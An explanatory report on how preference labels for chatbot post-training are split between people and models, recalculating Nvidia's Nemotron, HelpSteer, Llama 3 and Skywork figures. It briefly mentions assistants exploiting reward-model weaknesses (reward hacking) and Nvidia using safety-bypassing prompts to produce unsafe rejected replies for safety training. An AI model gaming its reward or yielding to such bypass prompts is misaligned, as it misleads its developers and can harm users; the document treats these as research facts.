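# Human and AI-generated preference labels in post-training, 2024–2026: what model reports claim

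## What is a preference label, and who or what can give one?

A preference label is a judgment that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Companies that build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude collect these labels in large numbers and train their models on them. People labeled the answers for the first such assistants. Language models now provide many of the labels, and between 2024 and 2026 some developers published figures on how the labeling was divided between people and models.

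A language model is trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. It can then continue a text, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards, and its purpose is to turn the model into an assistant. It can be small compared with pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that post-training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used less than 2 per cent of the compute and data of pretraining.

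### One prompt through the pipeline

In *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert shows two replies to the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish", one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and leaves the audience to guess which is which. Poem A is in rhyming couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. Poem B is looser, and mentions the goldfish's three-second memory and its hope for fresh flakes, or perhaps a castle.

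Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Someone writes a good answer to a prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce that text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, used about 13,000 prompts for this step. SFT needs a good answer to copy, and a good poem is hard to write. Lambert argues that judging is far easier than writing, for both people and models. Many readers who could not write either goldfish poem can still say which one they prefer.

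If a reader prefers poem A to poem B, the prompt and the two poems, with A marked as chosen and B as rejected, form a preference pair. The reader's verdict is the preference label. It can also record how strong the preference is. An early labelling screen at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters could not declare a tie. Training generally discards the strength and keeps just the winner. "Chosen" means only that the reader judged the poem better than the other one, so both poems might be poor or both excellent.

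Many developers next train a reward model on the pairs. A reward model takes a prompt and one answer and returns a number. Training pushes the number for the chosen answer above the number for the rejected one, using a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for turning comparisons into scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and P is the predicted probability that the labeller chooses A. P is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when A leads by one point, and 88 per cent when A leads by two. If the labeller chose A, training adjusts the reward model to raise P. After training on many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score responses that nobody has read.

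In reinforcement learning, the assistant model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its SFT version, because optimising too hard for a learned score tends to produce answers that score well without being good. When the reward model is trained on human labels, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues had people rank answers to about 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the rankings affected this last step only through the reward model trained to predict them.

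Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the assistant directly on preference data, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with RLHF, which uses the same data to train a reward model and then uses that model to train the assistant. In DPO, an answer's score depends on how much more probable the assistant being trained makes it than a frozen reference model does. One training step on the goldfish pair makes poem A more probable relative to poem B.

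Earlier, people gave all the preference labels. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT, and Meta's annotators chose between two answers at a time for Llama 2, released in 2023.

### What "human data" can refer to

Several pieces of work go into the goldfish example, and a person or a model can do each of them.

| Part of the example | A person's contribution | A model's or program's contribution |
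|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A user types it, or a paid labeller invents it | A model writes it from seed examples or rewrites an existing prompt |
| Two answers | A writer drafts one or both | One or two models write them, which is the usual case |
| Verdict | An annotator, an expert or a user picks the better answer | An LLM judge, a reward model or a verifier picks it |
| Later edit or check | A person corrects the chosen answer or reviews the label | A model revises the answer or filters out weak pairs |

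In datasets sold or published as human preference data, models nearly always wrote the answers, and "human" describes who judged them. For InstructGPT, customers and labellers supplied the prompts, OpenAI's own models wrote the answers, and contractors ranked them. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, people wrote a list of principles and a model used them to compare answers, so the labels came from the model.

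The word "synthetic" is just as flexible. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert defines synthetic data as training data "generated in some part from another AI model", a definition he calls very broad. Read literally, it covers the goldfish pair even if a careful human reader gave the verdict, because models wrote both poems. One developer could therefore call a dataset wholly synthetic and another could call it wholly human-labelled without either of them lying. A human share, the fraction that people produced, has no meaning until the developer says what it is a fraction of, such as prompts, answers, verdicts or edits.

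### Who or what gives the verdict

Paid annotators are the classic source of preference labels. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the training-data supplier Scale AI. Candidates who did well on a screening test received written instructions for each task and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Each contractor ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, which is faster than judging pairs one by one because a ranking of four answers yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. Even with this preparation, Ouyang and colleagues found that two labellers agreed only about 73 per cent of the time.

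The labels also depend on what the developer asks for. When helpfulness conflicted with other criteria, OpenAI prioritised helpfulness during training, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A contractor following the instructions could therefore have preferred one of two answers during training and the other in the final evaluation.

People need no special training to say which goldfish poem they prefer. But an annotator who cannot follow a mathematical proof or a change to a large program can judge only whether it looks convincing, so the developer needs someone trained in the subject. Such people are in short supply. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, that buyers of labels in high-demand areas such as mathematics and coding have to book the work weeks ahead.

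Users of a product also judge answers, typically unpaid and without instructions. ChatGPT has at times shown two answers side by side and asked which is better. Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, lets visitors compare answers from two models and allows a tie. Many products offer only a thumbs up or down, which rates a single answer. This doesn't produce a preference pair, but some training methods can use it. Collecting any of this feedback requires a product with enough users. The person voting is usually the person who asked, whereas a hired labeller has to guess what someone else wanted, a limitation that Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge in their own data. User votes are still noisy. When ChatGPT offered Lambert a choice, the two answers were very close in content. Whether a company trains on these votes or only uses them to compare models varies by application.

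An LLM judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to compare or score answers. The prompt contains the user's request, the two answers labeled A and B, and a statement of what to look for. In Constitutional AI, that statement was a principle from the human-written list, such as whether an answer is truthful. Early judges gave no explanation. The developer checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to A or B as its next word. Judges now more commonly write out their reasoning and then choose.

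A developer can also give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading an answer. For the goldfish prompt, the criteria might be that the poem is short, that it is about a goldfish and that the goldfish is optimistic. Both poems meet all three, so the judge would have to choose between them on vaguer criteria such as rhythm or charm.

According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using a model as a judge became workable with GPT-4 and models of its class, while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were not reliable enough. A model labels faster than a person and at a far lower cost per label, but its errors can be systematic. Studies that Lambert cites found that language models are inconsistent evaluators and favour their own writing. That bias would matter if GPT-4o judged the goldfish poems, since it wrote one of them.

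Reward models can label pairs as well as steer reinforcement learning. The developer has the reward model score poem A and poem B, and marks the higher-scoring poem as chosen. The reward model must first be trained on earlier labels, and it applies the preferences of whoever gave them to answers they never saw. The InstructGPT reward models agreed with the labellers whose choices they were trained on 72 per cent of the time, and with other labellers 70 per cent of the time, which is not far below the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other. A label from a reward model is still an AI label, because no person looked at the pair. A generative reward model (GenRM) writes out its reasoning before it scores. It works much like an LLM judge, but has been trained on preference labels for the job.

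For some prompts, the label doesn't depend on taste because a verifier, meaning a program or a known answer, can settle whether a reply is correct. For example, the final number matches the solution, or the code passes its tests. No verifier can rank Lambert's two poems, but if the prompt had required every sentence to start with the letter g, a few lines of code could check that. Lambert describes how to build preference pairs from such constraints. The developer runs the prompt once with the constraint and once without, marks the answer that obeys it as chosen, and stores both answers under the constrained prompt. The label costs almost nothing and correctly records which answer obeys the constraint, but it doesn't show whether the poem is good. Developers also use a verifier's result directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, which requires no preference pair.

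### Why the labels have to be fresh

If a developer trains a third model on the goldfish pair, the label compares two poems that the third model did not write. If that model writes flat, unrhymed verse, a label comparing A with B does little to correct it. Developers therefore prefer labels on answers from the model they are training. Such data is called "on-policy" because "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model that acts. Lambert notes that people in post-training use "on-policy" loosely, for answers from the current family of models.

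After a round of RLHF, the assistant writes differently, and the reward model has to score a kind of answer that was not in its training data. Developers can then gather new comparisons of the latest version's answers (on-policy data), train a new reward model and run another round. Ouyang and colleagues describe this loop, although most of their comparisons came from the SFT versions of the model. Llama 2 had 14 stages of data collection, by Lambert's count. Lambert concedes that the need for on-policy data is not well documented, and argues for it partly on the grounds that well-known developers kept collecting more of it. SFT examples don't have this problem, because the model only has to reproduce them.

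An LLM judge can label a new batch as soon as the model has written it. Collecting labels from people usually takes a contract with a data vendor. In Lambert's description, the buyer first has to find a vendor, and vendors with limited capacity favour large budgets and well-known names. The two then agree on detailed instructions that cover awkward cases, and the labels arrive in weekly batches. His example contract, which he counts as a smaller one, lasts six weeks and costs about $500,000. The buyer uses the early weeks for calibration and can expect to throw out more of those batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

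Teams do not always use the preference labels they buy. A team without a working training pipeline may spend the last weeks of data collection paying for labels on answers from a model it no longer trusts, and Lambert thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of such data never reaches a finished model. Outsiders can seldom check how many labels a team bought or used, since vendors' default terms often forbid the buyer to release the data. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have published all its human preference data and how they collected it, and he describes the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models as unknown.

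## What does Nvidia's figure of 98 per cent synthetic data count?

Few developers have published figures for how much of the work people did and how much models did. The chip company Nvidia did so in June 2024, when it released a family of three models called Nemotron-4 340B: a base model that had only been pretrained, an assistant called Instruct, and a reward model called Reward. In the abstract of the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), Nvidia wrote that over 98 per cent of the data in its "alignment process", its term for post-training, was synthetic. Most of the data in that total carries no preference labels, so the figure is not the share of preference labels that came from models.

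Nvidia reported using about 20,000 human-annotated items: 10,000 examples for SFT and 10,000 items from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings that it collected to train the reward model. It said it relied so little on people because collecting good data from them is slow and expensive, and because the existing datasets with permissive licences were no longer good enough to train the best assistants.

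### How Nvidia made the synthetic data

Nvidia created the prompts first. It asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral, for broad topics and then for subtopics of each. Staff collected more topics by hand, which brought the total to 3,000. Mixtral wrote questions about each topic and then rewrote them in more detail, because its first attempts were usually very short. Nvidia started instead from about 17,000 keywords for mathematics and about 12,000 for Python programming. It gave some prompts a constraint that a program can check, such as a limit of three paragraphs.

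Nvidia also used real prompts, which it took from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots, from ShareGPT, where people shared their ChatGPT conversations, and from the training problems of two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH. The real prompts were useful because they were harder. Nvidia's reward model rated Mixtral's answers to the synthetic prompts as more helpful on average than its answers to the real ones, and Nvidia concluded that the synthetic prompts were simpler. Nvidia must still have counted the examples it built on users' prompts as synthetic, because 20,000 human items already make up nearly all of the remaining 2 per cent.

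Models then wrote the answers. For SFT, one model wrote both sides of a three-turn conversation, following a description of the user's personality for the user's turns. Nvidia removed polite phrases such as "Thank you for" from those turns to make them look more like real questions, and dropped conversations that the reward model scored below a threshold. For preference pairs, several randomly chosen intermediate versions of the assistant answered each prompt. Nvidia also made harder pairs from several answers by its best model, since these are closer in quality.

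Nvidia used three methods to decide which answer in a pair was better. Where a problem had a known solution or a checkable constraint, a verifier marked a correct answer as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. Most prompts have no objective answer, and for these Nvidia first used an LLM judge. It showed the judge the two answers twice, in opposite orders, and kept the pair only if the judge preferred the same answer both times, which removed cases where the judge favoured whichever answer came first. In later versions of the dataset, Nvidia replaced the judge with its own reward model, scored each answer separately and chose the one with the higher score.

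Nvidia made the change because of results on RewardBench, a test for judges that Lambert and others published in 2024. The test consists of pairs of answers for which the better one is already settled, and a judge's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks that answer. In the Chat-Hard category, where the two answers are difficult to tell apart, the reward model scored 87 per cent and the LLM judge 54 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Nvidia considers this category the most relevant to labelling synthetic pairs.

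The gap is weaker evidence about LLM judges in general than it seems. Nvidia did not name the judge beside the figure, and its own comparison table shows three models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family scoring between 70 and 75 per cent on Chat-Hard. The reward model leads those by 12 to 17 points instead of 33. The test also has flaws. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) stopped using RewardBench in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a later Nvidia paper, partly because GPT-4 had decided which answer was correct for some Chat-Hard prompts. That favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels, but it shouldn't have helped Nvidia's, which was trained on human ratings.

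Nvidia repeated the process as pretraining went on. Mixtral generated the first batch of data, which Nvidia used to train an early version of Nemotron. That version outperformed Mixtral and generated the next batch. Nvidia found that a student model could surpass the model that generated its training data, because the student started from a stronger base model.

### What the reward model did after labelling

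Nvidia used the reward model's scores in training as well as for labelling. It noticed that some rejected answers were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, and that DPO taught the assistant to avoid these good answers too, because it uses only the information about which answer won. Nvidia therefore added reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), which tries to match the size of the gap between the two answers' scores.

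Let b be the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. Let a be the same gap according to the assistant, which RPO calculates in the same way as DPO. The loss is

σ(b) log(σ(b)/σ(a)) + (1 − σ(b)) log((1 − σ(b))/(1 − σ(a)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is zero when a equals b. If the chosen answer leads by 0.1, the target probability is 52 per cent and training barely separates the two answers. If it leads by 2, the target is 88 per cent.

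Nvidia ran DPO once and then RPO three times. Over the RPO rounds, the assistant's score on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions, rose from 61.7 to 79.9 per cent. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 Turbo marks out of ten, rose from 7.90 to 8.22. Nvidia reported no run that used human labels instead of the reward model's, so these gains don't show which labels would have worked better.

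### Recalculating the human share

Nvidia published the sizes of its training sets but not the calculation behind its percentage. The first SFT stage used about 800,000 coding examples, and the second used 200,000 examples covering all kinds of tasks. DPO used 160,000 preference pairs and RPO used 300,000. The table compares the number of human items with different totals.

| What the total includes | Size | Human items | Human share |
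|---|---|---|---|
| Both SFT stages and DPO | 1,160,000 | 20,000 | 1.7% |
| The same plus the RPO pairs | 1,460,000 | 20,000 | 1.4% |
| General SFT and DPO, without coding | 360,000 | 20,000 | 5.6% |
| General SFT only | 200,000 | 10,000 | 5.0% |
| DPO pairs only | 160,000 | 10,000 | 6.3% |
| RPO pairs only | 300,000 | 10,000 | 3.3% |
| Items that trained the reward model | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |

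The first two rows agree with "over 98 per cent" synthetic. The coding examples make up 69 per cent of the first total, and without them the synthetic share falls to about 94 per cent. Nvidia generated the coding examples by having one model mutate a small number of good seed problems and another check each new problem and its solution. A developer that needed fewer coding examples could use the same 20,000 human items and report a noticeably higher human share.

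The rows for general SFT assume that all 10,000 human SFT examples were in the second stage. The second row also assumes that the RPO set contains none of the DPO pairs. Nvidia says the RPO set had a "less harsh" quality filter, so it may well contain many of them. If it contains all of them, the total is 1,300,000 and the human share is 1.5 per cent.

The rows for preference pairs depend on what Nvidia meant when it wrote that it used HelpSteer2 for "reward model training and preference fine-tuning". If HelpSteer2 pairs went into the DPO set, people labelled about 6 per cent of it. If Nvidia meant only that the reward model trained on HelpSteer2 labelled the pairs, people may have labelled none of them directly.

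The synthetic share could also be lower. Nvidia added several outside datasets to teach particular skills, and it describes one of them, for answering questions about documents, as human-annotated. It does not say whether the 10,000 human SFT examples include this data. On the first total, about 3,200 more human items would bring the synthetic share down to exactly 98 per cent.

People also did work that doesn't appear in any row. They collected topics and keywords, wrote templates for assembling prompts, and wrote examples that a model imitated to produce requests an assistant cannot fulfil, such as those needing internet access. Trained annotators also compared the finished assistant with OpenAI's GPT-4-1106-preview on 136 prompts. Nemotron won 28 per cent of the comparisons, lost 25 per cent and tied the rest. A count of training data rightly excludes this evaluation, but it was a way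 for people to help judge whether the largely synthetic data had worked.

The last row of the table matters most for preference labels. Nvidia reports that the reward model, trained entirely on human ratings, ranked most of the preference pairs. So most of Nvidia's AI labels are predictions of how HelpSteer2's annotators would have rated the answers. These predictions can be wrong, and they also reflect what the reward model's base model learned in pretraining. Even so, the 10,000 human items influenced the assistant far more than their share of 1 or 2 per cent suggests.

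### How many judgments are in one human item

HelpSteer2's annotators rated answers on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Nvidia trained the reward model to predict all five ratings by replacing the base model's last layer with one that outputs five numbers. A weighted sum of these gives the overall score. Nvidia found that training on the ratings separated helpfulness from length better than training only on which answer won, which can teach a reward model to prefer long answers even when they are unhelpful.

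HelpSteer2 therefore contains far more than 10,000 human judgments, though the exact number depends on details that the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* omits. If each item is a pair of answers and three to five people rated each answer, HelpSteer2 contains between 300,000 and 500,000 individual ratings (10,000 pairs × 2 answers × 5 attributes × 3 to 5 people). If each item is a single answer, the range is 150,000 to 250,000. The assumption of three to five people is based on Wang and colleagues, who report that many annotators per sample for HelpSteer2-Preference, a follow-up dataset of 9,125 samples in which people compared two answers directly.

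Comparing those ratings with 160,000 AI-labelled pairs would be misleading, because the reward model also gives five numbers for each answer. The remaining difference is the number of people who judge each item. If, as before, 10,000 of the DPO pairs came from HelpSteer2 and AI labels decided the other 150,000, counting each annotator's view of a pair separately gives 30,000 to 50,000 human judgments and 150,000 AI judgments. This raises the human share of the same DPO set from 6 per cent to between 17 and 25 per cent.

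The published sizes also leave out some of the AI judgments. Nvidia ran the LLM judge on every pair twice and discarded the pairs on which its verdicts conflicted. It also discarded conversations that the reward model scored too low. Nvidia didn't report how many items it discarded at either step, so outsiders can't count the judgments its models made.

### HelpSteer3

Nvidia kept buying human labels after Nemotron-4. HelpSteer3, released in March 2025, contains 40,476 samples, more than four times as many as HelpSteer2-Preference. Each sample has a conversation, two answers from different models and a human preference between them. Users wrote the original prompts, and 17 models wrote the answers, including Nemotron-4 340B Instruct. So the data used to train later Nvidia judges includes human opinions of a model that Nvidia had trained mostly on synthetic data.

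Wang and colleagues explain why they didn't label the data with GPT-4, which had been used for two earlier datasets. GPT-4 got only 86 per cent of RewardBench right, well behind the best reward models trained on careful human labels. It is also known to prefer its own answers, and OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of data that it labelled. Elsewhere in the paper they reject RewardBench as unreliable, but one of the flaws they identify would tend to raise GPT-4's score, so the comparison probably holds.

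More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI recruited them for general, science and coding prompts, and the translation company Translated did so for prompts in 13 languages other than English. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and coding annotators needed software engineering experience. They could search the internet to check facts but could not use language models. Between three and five people judged each sample on a six-point scale, from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", with no option for a tie. Each wrote a sentence or two explaining the choice.

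Nvidia then reduced these judgments to one number per sample by averaging the three that agreed most closely and rounding the result. It removed a sample if even those three were too far apart, or if any annotator said that neither answer was valid. The 40,476 remaining samples therefore represent 121,428 retained judgments, out of between 121,428 and about 202,000 collected for those samples. Nvidia published the samples with a rounded average of zero, which amounts to a tie, but did not use them to train reward models.

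This filtering affects the published measure of agreement. The three remaining annotators agree strongly, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance). Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to strict recruitment and partly to the removal of outliers and disputed samples. The figure shows that the final labels are consistent, but not how often people disagreed before the filtering.

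The choice of vendor may also have influenced the labels. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave clear verdicts, while Translated's gave many hedged ones. The paper suggests that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to judge more decisively, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and the two answers closer in quality. The data cannot show which explanation is right because each vendor worked on different prompts.

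### Nemotron 3 Nano and the count of AI judgments

Nvidia's post-training had changed a great deal by December 2025. Nemotron 3 Nano, a much smaller model designed for reasoning and using software tools, was trained on more than 18 million samples in SFT. Most reinforcement learning then took place on tasks with verifiable answers. The task counts in Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) add up to about 350,000, and an LLM judge grades the answers to at least 15,000 of them. For most of the others, a program checks a final answer, runs some code or inspects a database, so the grading doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

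Nvidia uses preferences in a separate stage, which it calls RLHF. A GenRM, which Nvidia built from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B, judges the replies. It reads a conversation and two possible replies, describes their strengths and weaknesses, and then gives three numbers: a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each reply, and a ranking from 1 (the first reply is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

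Nvidia trained the GenRM by reinforcement learning, using the labels in its dataset as the correct answers. The GenRM's reward falls by one for each point of difference between its three numbers and the labels, and by 10 if it breaks the required format. If the labels are 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the GenRM gives 5 and 2 with a ranking of 1, its reward is −2. The GenRM made eight attempts at each comparison in a training batch, so Nvidia used each label to grade eight AI judgments at a time. Nvidia also included every sample a second time with the two replies swapped.

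HelpSteer3, which has 40,476 labelled pairs, and a subset of visitors' votes from the Arena website were the two human sources among the three that supplied labels. Nvidia kept only the Arena votes it could use commercially and did not state how many remained. The full collection has 140,000 votes, going by its name, so the two human sources together hold between 40,476 and about 180,000 labelled pairs.

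The remaining source was a synthetic safety set, also of unstated size. Nvidia labelled its pairs without comparing the two answers. For a harmful request, it generated a safe reply and marked it as chosen, and marked an unsafe reply as rejected, often obtaining the unsafe one with prompts known to get around a model's safety training. For a harmless request, it marked a helpful reply as chosen and a needless refusal as rejected. A safety classifier, itself a model, checked replies. People labelled all of the data behind Nemotron-4's reward model. The human share is lower for Nano's GenRM, but it cannot be calculated without the sizes of two of the three sources.

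Nvidia then ran RLHF on the same set of prompts. In each update, Nano wrote 16 replies to each of 128 prompts. Nvidia arranged each prompt's replies in a circle, and the GenRM compared each one with the next. This takes 16 comparisons per prompt, and every reply appears in two of them, once in each position. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons per prompt, or 15,360 per update, which Nvidia considered too much computation. A reply's basic reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores. If the two replies in a comparison have the same score, the ranking is used to adjust their scores. For example, with two scores of 4 and a ranking of 2, the first reply rises to 5.5 and the second falls to 2.5. Nvidia then adjusted the rewards to favour shorter replies, because Nano had begun to write ever longer reasoning.

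The GenRM therefore makes 2,048 comparisons in every update. After 20 updates, it has made more comparisons than HelpSteer3 has samples. After 60, the total exceeds the number of individual human judgments Nvidia kept for HelpSteer3, and after 89 it exceeds the largest possible number of labelled pairs in HelpSteer3 and the Arena votes combined. Nvidia didn't state how many updates it ran, so the total for the stage is unknown. People made none of these comparisons, but most of the GenRM's preference training outside safety came from human labels.

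If Nvidia repeated its 2024 calculation for Nano, the human share would fall even though there were far more human labels. HelpSteer3's 40,476 samples are 0.2 per cent of the 18 million SFT samples, and adding every Arena vote would raise this to only 1 per cent. Nearly all of the fall comes from the growth in SFT data.

Counts of preference pairs can be just as unstable. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes an experiment in which Nvidia used DPO to try to stop the model calling tools that it did not have. Nvidia had the model attempt 2,000 mathematics and science problems 32 times each. It then made about 50,000 preference pairs, labelled by whether an answer was correct and whether the model had called an unavailable tool. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the rate of such calls fell from 8.3 to 0.7 per cent. But Nvidia saw similar benefits with 10,000 pairs or fewer. By using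 50,000 pairs instead of 10,000, it could have reported five times as many AI-labelled pairs, and a much lower human share, for almost the same effect. Nvidia left DPO out of the released model because reinforcement learning had already achieved comparable results.

Nvidia continued to train the judge on human labels for the two larger models in the Nemotron 3 series, which followed in 2026. For the mid-sized model, it trained a GenRM on HelpSteer3, Arena votes and an unstated amount of newer human preference data. It also began to give the GenRM written principles to apply, for example on how the assistant should describe itself. While developing the largest model, Nvidia observed that more capable assistants were better at exploiting weaknesses in a reward model, particularly a smaller one. It therefore built the GenRM from the largest model itself and added training data, but again did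 not state how much it added or what share of the addition came from people.

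## Where do people rank, edit or check the answers?

The annotators behind Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets judged model-written answers without editing them. For Llama 3, a family of open models documented in July 2024, Meta had annotators talk to the models, choose between their answers and then try to improve the chosen answer.

### Ranking and editing in Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that after each round of post-training, Meta had annotators talk to several models. These were trained on different mixes of data, so one might be better at code than another. At every turn, two of the models replied, and the annotator picked the better reply and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. Meta also encouraged annotators to improve the chosen reply, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to fix and letting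 it try again.

Suppose an annotator prefers the first goldfish poem and replaces a weak line in it. Meta then ranks the edited poem above the original, and the original above the rejected one. This ranking gives three preference pairs, but the annotator compared only the original and rejected poems. The other two labels depend on the assumption that the edit improved the poem. That assumption is safe when a person corrects a wrong date, but less safe when a model rewrites a whole answer after one line of feedback. Meta describes a general quality check on its annotators' work, but no step in which anyone compares the edited answer with the original.

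Meta used the four levels to filter its comparisons, although training usually ignores the strength of a preference. It trained only on pairs that the annotator had marked "significantly better" or "better", and discarded the rest because the two answers were too similar. The filter probably removed more pairs as the models improved and their answers became harder to tell apart, although Meta also made the prompts more complex in later rounds. Meta doesn't report how many comparisons it discarded.

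Meta repeated the cycle six times. In each round, it trained the reward model on every usable comparison collected so far, so a comparison from the first round could help train all six reward models. It ran DPO mainly on the latest batches, whose answers were closest to what the current model would write.

The annotators' judgments also shaped the SFT data. They made one comparison for each prompt they wrote, and Meta trained the reward model on such comparisons. Meta then typically had its latest model produce 10 to 30 more answers to each prompt and used the reward model to pick the best one for the SFT data. Meta calls this rejection sampling.

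Meta changed its annotation procedure for teaching Llama 3 to use tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. A model may write several messages before it answers the user, for example one that calls the tool and another that interprets the result, so annotators judged each message separately. They chose between two versions of the message or, if both had major problems, edited one. The chosen or edited message then became part of the conversation. In ordinary chat, annotators stated a preference before editing, but here they could edit instead of stating a preference. Meta first trained the model on synthetic examples of tool use so that annotators would have fewer messages to edit.

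### What Meta's percentages measure

Meta published a breakdown of its human comparisons by subject and a similar one for its SFT examples. A model wrote the answers in most of the SFT examples.

| Subject | Share of human comparisons | Share of SFT examples |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Code | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 21.2% |
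| Exam-like questions | not listed | 8.1% |
| Long documents | not listed | 0.1% |

Most of Meta's human comparisons cover general English, where verifiers are rarely useful. Code, reasoning and tools together make up 13 per cent of the comparisons but 36 per cent of the SFT examples, and Meta could use verifiers for much of that material.

The comparison shares count turns rather than conversations, because Meta split each conversation into one example per turn. General English conversations were the longest, averaging 4.1 turns, compared with 1.6 for reasoning and tools. Dividing each share by its category's average number of turns suggests that general English accounted for closer to 70 per cent of the conversations. The multilingual share is spread across the seven languages besides English that Meta worked on, so each received on average only about 0.7 per cent of the comparisons.

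Meta did not publish the number of comparisons, so a reader cannot tell whether Llama 3 needed more human labels than its predecessor. *Llama 2* (2023) compared statistics on Meta's preference data with those of open datasets from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. For Llama 3, Meta gave only shares, such as 6.9 per cent for code, and average lengths. It wrote that "a portion" of the data has three ranked answers, but did not say how many chosen answers the annotators edited. The breakdown covers only comparisons that people made, so it does not show how the verdicts were divided between people and models.

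Two other statements by Meta describe who wrote the training text, so they don't supply the missing split between human and AI preference labels. Meta writes that "most of our training data is model-generated" when it explains why the post-training data needed careful cleaning. That would be true even if people had given every preference label. Meta also reports that SFT included more than 2.7 million synthetic code examples.

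Meta also reports that 2.4 per cent of its multilingual SFT data consists of human annotations. Linguists and native speakers produced these, and most are open-ended prompts. If this multilingual data is the same as the 3.0 per cent in the breakdown, the human annotations make up about 0.07 per cent of all the SFT examples, or one in 1,400. That figure leaves out much of what people contributed to the multilingual data:

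- 44.2 per cent came from existing datasets for other language tasks, including exam questions and translated texts, which people presumably wrote in large part.
- 34.6 per cent was synthetic reasoning data that Meta had machine-translated.
- 18.8 per cent came from rejection sampling, so people had supplied the prompts and a reward model trained on human preferences had picked the answers.

None of these percentages describes preference labels.

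### Did Llama 3 learn from synthetic preference pairs?

Meta writes that each round of its post-training consists of SFT followed by DPO "on examples collected either via human annotations or generated synthetically". This could mean that each stage used both kinds of data, or only that the two stages together did.

The more detailed descriptions support the narrower meaning. Meta generated its synthetic code for SFT. It relied on synthetic SFT data for long documents because reading them was too tedious for annotators, and it ran DPO on the usual short examples. It collected human preferences for tool use and for following a developer's instructions about tone or format. None of these descriptions mentions a preference pair labelled by a model.

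Meta's account of Llama 3 is unclear in two cases. To discourage the model from inventing facts, Meta had it answer questions about passages from its pretraining data, used the model to judge the answers, and generated refusals for questions it consistently got wrong. Meta does not state whether it used these refusals as SFT examples or as the chosen answers in preference pairs. For safety, Meta added adversarial and borderline prompts to the DPO data, and found that training worked particularly well when the two answers in a pair were very different. It describes "crafting" these pairs but does not state who or what wrote the answers or chose between them.

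Meta used synthetic preference pairs in its experiments with images, which had not led to a released model when it published the report. It had a language model insert a subtle error, such as a wrong object or a calculation mistake, into a good answer about an image, and marked the altered version as rejected. It also used answers that lost in rejection sampling as rejected answers. Human annotators supplied other pairs and could correct the chosen answer. Meta left this optional because editing every answer would have reduced the number of comparisons it could collect.

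People probably gave most of the preference labels for the text models, and nearly all of the helpfulness labels. Meta doesn't confirm this, and the size of the safety data is unknown.

### How Skywork extended a small human-checked set

In 2025, Skywork, an AI company, collected 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, and tried to find out which of their labels it could trust. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting set of 26 million pairs, which Skywork used to train eight reward models.

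Liu and colleagues worked in two stages. The first took eight iterations and covered roughly a million pairs, including all those that had originally come with human labels. A language model wrote notes on each pair, giving the type of task, whether the question had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what a good reply would need, and a guideline for judging that pair. Human annotators used these notes to check a small part of the pairs, which the paper calls gold data. Language models labelled the rest, which became silver data.

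Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on the silver data and tested it on the gold data to find its mistakes. For every gold pair on which it chose the wrong answer, they retrieved the eight most similar unchecked pairs for language models to label. If the reward model was right but unsure, they retrieved fewer pairs, 8 × (1 − p) rounded up, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. They therefore retrieved four pairs when p was 60 per cent and one when it was 90 per cent.

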